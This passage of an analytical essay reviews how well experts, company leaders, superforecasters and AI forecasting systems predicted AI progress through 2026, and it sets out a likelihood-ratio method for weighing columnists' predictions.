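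The allowance also explains why AI Forecast Ledger could judge bold claims so differently, with one success in five. A strict grader would count a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would count it as a near success. His rule is useful for short deadlines, but it becomes very hard to refute if a reader extends longer ones in proportion. In a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, the article Todd was regrading, a reader recalled that in 2023 Dario Amodei had described something like AGI as two to three years away. Allowing three times as long would extend that deadline to 2032.

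The result for leaders depends heavily on which claims a grader includes. Amodei's prediction about AI-written code roughly fits Todd's window if it referred to Anthropic's own code. *2025 in AI predictions* marked it false, but a reader disputed the verdict because "90% of the code" could mean lines of code. Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human fits less well. A better test would collect every dated claim by the heads of the main companies before checking any.

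Most of the forecasts in the table also depended on whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, which Todd says nobody knew in early 2025. It did, which pushed benchmark scores up together and probably helped revenue. If progress had slowed, many of the same forecasts would have been too high, and the superforecasters might have been the most accurate. The 18 months are therefore closer to one independent test than to six. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that slower measures such as GDP and employment would show no large effects by now.

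On at least one question, superforecasters expected faster AI progress than experts or the public did. According to a Forecasting Research Institute summary quoted by Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' results on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, in 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems already equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. If so, all three dates were too late, and the superforecasters' was the closest. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024, so nobody knows how the superforecasters would do against today's systems.

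Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts and says that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. The AI Futures Project's own figures were slightly lower. By either estimate, the scenario was too fast overall, though its revenue forecast was far too low. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median.

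### The forecast that almost everyone missed

Mathematics provides the best example of a commentator beating the forecasts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Formal validation could take years, but if the proof is correct, Todd's Brier score for that forecast will be 0.93², or 0.86.

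Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such results in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A reader who had switched from trusting the markets to trusting Marcus after he was right about GPT-5 would have been wrong this time. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, but nobody could have known from the prediction itself that he would be right.

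### Impressive models and useful ones

Some writers accept that AI has improved quickly but doubt that it has changed the world much. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, says that the people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, which makes it more puzzling that AI has not brought economic growth or job losses. Todd agrees that AI has not had these effects on GDP and employment. They disagree about how much credit the industry deserves for being right about the technology when its larger promise was to transform the world.

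Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasting survey quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. (A timeline here is someone's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.) The first half of his claim fits the survey well, since its respondents had short timelines and their benchmark forecasts were mostly close.

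Revenue is harder to reconcile with the second half. The respondents expected $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion, so spending on AI grew much faster than even the short-timeline forecasters had predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports Patel but that revenue may be a counterexample. The share of work tasks done with AI's help also grew faster than most LEAP forecasters expected, which counts against him too.

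Patel could reply that people often pay for a tool before it helps them much. A company that buys AI subscriptions for all its staff adds to OpenAI's revenue at once, whether or not the company's output rises. He could also cite Naam's finding that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. So Patel appears to be right about how much work AI gets done and wrong about how quickly people would use and pay for it. A forecaster would have to ask about the work and the adoption separately, because "useful" covers both.

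### Why their errors differ

Commentators have more to gain from boldness than forecasters do because, as Tetlock said, diffidence is a poor way to get media attention. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls pundits who were certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, sometimes apologized, and were telling people what to believe again the following week. A forecaster who makes the same mistake under a proper scoring rule gets a worse score, which stays on the record. Skeptics can get attention by being bold just as optimists can, and Marcus's "pure fantasy" was as bold as anything Schmidt said.

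Company leaders' incentives mostly favor predicting rapid progress, as Redwood Research noted in Amodei's case. Expectations of rapid progress help them raise money, recruit staff and win customers. But leaders also see unreleased models and internal results that outside forecasters don't. The reader who commented on *The case for AGI by 2030* considered leaders' statements weak evidence because of their incentives, and preferred the views of independent experts and superforecasters. In the surveys the reader cited, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116, and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081.

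By Todd's measures, that advice would have led readers to people who underestimated progress by more than the leaders exaggerated it. Knowing what a speaker stands to gain helps readers guess whether the speaker is overstating or understating progress, but not by how much. Todd says critics accused him of falling for company hype in his March 2025 article, which he now thinks was too cautious. Zvi complains that many people waited for a report from METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal pace.

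Forecasters tend to start from past rates, as many respondents to the 2025 survey did with revenue, and this works badly when the rate changes. Todd often chose a number halfway between the older, slower trend in capabilities and the newer, faster one. This was reasonable in early 2025, because someone who thinks two trends are equally likely should give a median between them, even though it will be wrong whichever trend continues. Such a forecaster can still do well over many independent questions, but AI forecasts for a single year may all depend on the same trend.

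Todd also made an easy mistake in arithmetic by expecting a low benchmark score to rise by the same number of points each year. Low scores tend to multiply instead. At the pace that takes a score from 2% to 4% in a year, a score of 10% could reach 20% a year later, rather than 12%, though the rise has to slow as the score approaches 100%. Forecasters who add points will therefore expect too little from a model that has only begun to solve a benchmark's problems.

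The choice of questions affects the results for both commentary and forecasts. Organizers need questions with clear answers, so many are about benchmarks. Naam argues that automatic grading favors tidy tasks over messy real work. Epoch AI gives RE-Bench as an example because its tasks have quick feedback and few things going on at once, unlike research in a codebase of millions of lines. Companies also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so scores can rise faster than general ability. A record based on these questions may therefore exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI as a whole.

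Commentators can write about questions that have no benchmark, such as whether a company's staff trust its chatbot, and nobody scores most of what they say. Forecasting platforms cover few of these questions. Alexander complains that the platforms have few questions of general interest and constant trouble over how questions resolve. He expects AI forecasters to help, because anyone could ask one for a probability on the day a column appears. He is less sure how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, and much commentary takes that form.

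### What commentary can add

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a version of Yglesias who is usually wrong about testable claims but still does great work by explaining why wealth statistics mislead. He also values people who are often badly wrong but occasionally right when nobody else is. Such people would lose money on a prediction market but still introduce important ideas.

But a good explanation doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Alexander agreed with an article by Yglesias arguing that inflation in 2021 would be mild, and said he had learned a lot from it. Yglesias had given a 90% chance that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would stay at or below 3% all year. Core inflation was above 5% by December, which gave his forecast a Brier score of 0.81. Because Yglesias had published a probability with his argument, readers could see that it had failed.

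In her 2020 report "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra forecast that AGI would arrive in the 2050s. She estimated how quickly AI developers were gaining computing power and how much they would need to train a system with human-level abilities. For the second estimate, she combined five guesses, one of which was based on the human brain. Her forecast was the date when developers would have enough computing power to meet that requirement.

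Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges Ajeya Cotra's median forecast of 2053 for transformative AI no longer plausible, with most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centers, as she had expected, and most of the critics who challenged her assumptions were wrong. Tom Davidson's later version of her model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved the median only to 2043.

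Cotra's report also introduced the idea of time horizons, the task lengths that METR now measures and LEAP asks its panel to predict. The report was a numerical forecast, but its date for AGI proved less useful than the idea of time horizons and its explanation of why AI would improve.

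## How to weigh an informed guess

Readers usually find a prediction about AI in a column that includes neither the writer's track record nor a matching forecast. They can still judge how probable the prediction is by making an estimate without considering the column, then deciding how much the column should change that estimate.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a columnist writes in October 2026, "By this time next year, AI agents will be paying their way." (The columnist is invented, but the survey figures below are McKinsey's.)

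1. Restate the claim with a date and a test. "Paying their way" could mean almost anything, but in McKinsey's 2026 survey 37% of firms reported that AI had some effect on their earnings. The claim can become "McKinsey's 2027 survey will put that share at 45% or more." This covers all AI and not only agents, so it is a substitute for what she wrote, but anyone can check it.
2. Find a starting estimate that owes nothing to the columnist, such as a base rate, a trend or an aggregate forecast. If no platform has asked the question, the survey itself is the best guide. The share reporting an effect on earnings was flat over the past year, which favors a low number. The share of large firms scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%, though, and earnings may follow after a delay. An estimate of 20% seems reasonable, and another reader might say 10% or 30%.
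3. Ask what she knows that the estimate lacks. If she interviewed a dozen finance directors who are about to report savings, she knows something new. If she read the same survey, she doesn't.
4. Adjust the estimate, using the rule below.
5. Record the restated claim, the estimates before and after the adjustment, the reason for it, and the date to check. After a few dozen entries, the reader can compute a Brier score for each set of estimates and find out whether reading columns has helped.

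### The updating rule

The rule for the fourth step uses odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the commentator makes such a claim when it is true, divided by how often they make it when it is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

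In a hypothetical set of 50 questions like this one, the predicted change happened 10 times. The columnist is selective about what she predicts, while an enthusiast at another newspaper predicts a breakthrough nearly every time.

| | Columnist | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the change when it came | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Predicted the change when it didn't come | 8 of 40 (20%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
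| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.125 |
| New odds, starting from 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| New estimate, starting from 20% | 43% | 22% |

The columnist's prediction more than doubles the estimate, while the enthusiast's barely changes it. Counting each person's correct predictions gives the same answer. Six of the columnist's 14 predictions came true (43%), compared with 9 of the enthusiast's 41 (22%).

A commentator's silence is also evidence. The columnist is silent about 40% of the changes that happen and 80% of those that don't, a ratio of 0.5, so that silence lowers the estimate from 20% to 11%. The enthusiast's silence has the same ratio (10% ÷ 20%), so a reader can ignore most of what he writes but still lower the estimate when he doesn't predict a change.

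### Why a hit rate can't replace the ratio

In this example, the hit rates equal the new estimates only because the past questions had the same 20% base rate as the new one. If the same two people wrote about changes that happen 80% of the time, the columnist's hit rate would be 92% and the enthusiast's 82%. That 82% is almost twice the columnist's hit rate on questions with a 20% base rate, but the enthusiast's predictions would still provide almost no evidence that a change will happen.

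Finley's tornado forecasts show that the reverse is possible. He was correct less often than someone who always said "no tornado", but he predicted a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one came and on only 72 of the 2,752 when none did. His likelihood ratio was therefore about 21, and a warning from him raised the chance of a tornado from 1.8% to 28%, which was high enough to justify sheltering in a cellar.

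Hardly anybody keeps count of the occasions on which a commentator said nothing. A reader who knows the hit rate and can estimate the base rate can work backwards instead:

likelihood ratio = odds from the hit rate ÷ odds from the base rate

The State of AI Report had 33 full hits in 69 predictions, which gives odds of 0.92. If outsiders would have given those events a 25% chance on average, the ratio is about 2.75, close to the columnist's. If they would have said 45%, it is 1.12, close to the enthusiast's. (This is rough, because the predictions varied in difficulty.)

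### When the record is too short

Few commentators have made enough comparable predictions to estimate a ratio. Even for the invented columnist, with 50 graded occasions, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 6.7. Her prediction could therefore justify raising a 20% probability to anywhere from 25% to 63%. Most real records are shorter than hers, and short records are very uncertain, as the self-graded lists showed.

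This is a good reason not to report the result to the nearest percentage point, but a weaker reason to drop the rule, because a reader who is impressed or unimpressed by a column is already using some ratio without having chosen it. For an unfamiliar writer, a ratio between 1 and 2 is a sensible default, which raises a 20% chance to 33% at most. Even the State of AI Report, whose record is longer and better documented than most, would have a ratio of 2 or less if its events had an average chance of about a third or more. The reader can use a higher ratio if the column contains evidence that would be hard to get if the claim were false, such as a leaked budget or a signed contract.

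Running the calculation with both a low ratio and a high one also helps. If a manager would buy the software at both 25% and 63%, the ratio doesn't affect the decision.

### What the forecast already includes

Suppose the 20% came from a prediction market whose traders read the column this morning. The price already reflects the column, so multiplying by 3 would count it twice. The right multiplier now comes only from questions that the market puts at 20%. It is how often the columnist predicts a change when one comes, divided by how often she predicts one when none comes. If the traders have used everything she knows, that ratio is 1.

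Market and crowd forecasts are hard to improve on. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examines 527 sets of forecasts from ForecastBench, almost all made by AI systems. For half its questions, ForecastBench normally gives forecasters a number taken from a market or crowd forecast on another platform. In 442 of the sets, the forecasts were significantly less accurate than that number, and no set was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the number. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the number unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made it less accurate.

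Columnists might do better than those models, particularly when they have done some reporting. The test is also hard, because half of the market prices were within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to improve on them. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%.

A source that is less accurate than a prediction market can still improve a forecast based on the market's prices. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was slightly less accurate than market prices on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The system's errors must have differed from the market's. Someone who already has a forecast may therefore get more from a columnist who is often wrong for unusual reasons than from one who is usually right but agrees with everyone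 else.

The dates of commentary and forecasts matter as well. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems, dated from June 16 to August 11. A column from late July could contain news that came too late for the June forecasts but is included in the August ones.

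### Two writers, one source

If a second columnist with a ratio of 3 makes the same prediction from separate evidence, the odds rise to 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or 69%. If both columnists rely on the same leaked memo, the second prediction adds nothing and the estimate stays at 43%. Many cases fall in between. For example, a second writer who phoned the company and confirmed that the memo is real might deserve a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the estimate to 53%.

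The only reliable way to tell these cases apart is to trace each claim to its first-hand source. Much commentary about AI progress draws on METR's chart of task lengths or on figures that Anthropic publishes about itself, so ten articles may all repeat the same piece of evidence.

The name on a source can mislead too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* describes a summary, attributed to the Financial Times, on the prediction market. The summary had apparently come from a site called Pravda Trump, which had presented as settled what the newspaper had hedged. Anyone who read both the newspaper and the summary would have seen what looked like two confirmations, although the second was a distorted copy of the first.

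### A writer with something to sell

A financial interest lowers the likelihood ratio because it gives people a reason to make a claim even when it is false. Axios' *Prediction markets get their own media company* (2026) quotes Richard Greenfield, an investor in a media company launching in partnership with Polymarket, as saying that prediction markets have repeatedly been right when pollsters and pundits were wrong. He may be right, but if an investor in his position would say so 95% of the time when it was true and 85% of the time when it wasn't, the ratio is 1.12, about the same as the enthusiast's.

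A speaker's interest in a claim matters less when they also know something outsiders don't. A company leader's six-month prediction can therefore be worth keeping if the deadline is read as six to 18 months. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than usual. For example, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) is by a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts. He thinks AI systems are now close to human performance, but it is more informative that he calls their recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than stringent contests, because that remark goes against his interest.

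### Claims with no deadline

Someone who predicts every year that the AI bubble will burst would do so whether or not a crash was coming in the next 12 months. Their prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the question "Will it burst by the end of 2027?", even if they are right in the end. Their article may still contain evidence about timing, such as a large debt that falls due in 2027, which the reader can weigh separately.

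If the writer gives no date, the reader should choose the one that matters for their decision. The reader can convert a long-range probability into a shorter-range one by assuming that the event is equally likely in every year it hasn't yet happened. A 50% chance within ten years is then about 7% a year and 13% within two years. This assumption is crude for AI, because an event that depends on better models may be much less likely in the first year than in the ninth.

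### Questions that nobody has forecast

When no forecast exists, a reader can start from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event next year from *n* past years in which it happened *s* times:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If something hasn't happened in any of the past five years, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of it happening next year at 1 ÷ 7, or 14%. The rule assumes that next year will resemble the others, so it suits lawsuits and mergers better than benchmark records.

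A reader can also buy a forecast from an AI system. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes and gave a probability of 7%, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question's wording. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

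The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among independent forecasters, because AI forecasters often rely on similar models. *FutureEval spring results* reports that, in a survey after Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, the ten highest-scoring respondents outside Metaculus all said they used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 for their final forecasts.

### How good the machine forecasters are

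In 2025 AI systems were about level with ordinary forecasters and clearly behind the best ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The most accurate, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 (lower is better) and did significantly worse than the experts Metaculus had paid to forecast. Lu calls the models only "ostensibly" better than the human crowd, because the crowd's score comes from other studies with different questions. o3's score was better than the crowd's in one of those studies (0.149) but worse than in another (0.121).

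Metaculus has compared a team of the best bots with a team of its professional forecasters five times, on identical questions:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
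| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals', averaged over the questions. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. With 99 questions, the 2026 gap is too small to distinguish from luck. But if everyone had competed together, professionals would still have taken nine of the top ten individual places.

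AI models have caught up with ordinary Metaculus users a little more slowly than the company expected. In a February press release about its FutureEval benchmark, Metaculus (2026) projected that the models would pass its community's combined forecast by April and professional forecasters by mid-2027. In May the models were still approaching the community's level, according to a chart that Astral Codex Ten describes. The chart covers general-purpose models with a standard prompt, and specialised systems do better.

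Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench in 2025. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and Good Judgment objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

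On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The seasonal contest is open to people and machines, and AI systems also came second and fifth. (The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* confirms the top two places.) Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

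A single Cup is weak evidence of who forecasts best. Lu cites a calculation that over 50 questions, about the number in a Cup, a forecaster whose probabilities contain random errors would still beat one with perfect probabilities 24% of the time. Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The questions also resolve within about four months, and nobody has yet properly tested AI forecasters over the one to three years that most AI commentary covers.

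Preseen, which came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in September, is trying to apply this procedure at scale. Hindustan Times reports that the company "is trying to score news pundits' track records" and will use the scores to decide which pundits to include in its forecasts. The newspaper gives no results, so whether the scores improve anything is unknown. If the project works, Preseen will have graded far more columns than any reader could, though it will also have to decide what each columnist meant, as Habryka did with Marcus. Its forecasts would then already include the columnists' information, so readers who adjusted them for the same columns would count those columns twice.

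For now, an AI forecast is most useful as the starting estimate in the second step. The reader should ask the system to forecast the restated claim, with its date and test, and leave out the columnist's name and argument. The system may find the column anyway, so the sources it cites are worth checking. Telling the Future warns that these systems can't open some web pages, and that they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident.

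Readers should also decide which kinds of question they will trust AI forecasters on before they see the forecasts. Alexander asked two systems for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. His own movement is campaigning for such a treaty. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He kept his hopes, arguing that AI forecasters haven't proved themselves on anything like this, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his hopes. His reason is fair, but it would have been more convincing if he had given it before he saw the numbers.

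### When to trust a trend over a crowd

Human and machine forecasters have both done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the September Cup.

Alexander heard two explanations from people who study forecasting. One is that AI abilities rise together, so the misses since 2022 amount to a single large error and may not recur. The other is that AI is an unusual field, in which reasoning from a big idea, such as the rule that more computing power makes better models, works better than the normally superior method of starting from the historical base rate and adjusting a little. A few years of correlated results can't show which explanation is right, so a reader should adjust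 the crowd's forecasts of AI ability upward modestly. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise a 20% forecast to 27%.

Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem. The researchers told Alexander that the forecaster then gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

When people have measured a quantity on one scale for several years, a better check is to calculate the growth rate that the crowd's forecast implies. The LEAP experts' forecast of task lengths implied much slower growth than the recent pace. The trend is the better starting estimate unless forecasters can name something that will slow growth, such as a shortage of electricity or a score nearing 100%, in which case they may be right to go below it. The crowd is usually the better guide to court rulings and votes in Congress, which have no trend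 to extend. Even in AI, trend extrapolation has failed to predict firsts such as the Olympiad gold medal.

The trend also has to be in the quantity that the test measures. The invented columnist could point to benchmark scores that climb every few months, but her restated claim is about the share of firms that report an effect on earnings, which didn't change last year. A reader who relies on the trend in that share should start with an estimate below 20%.
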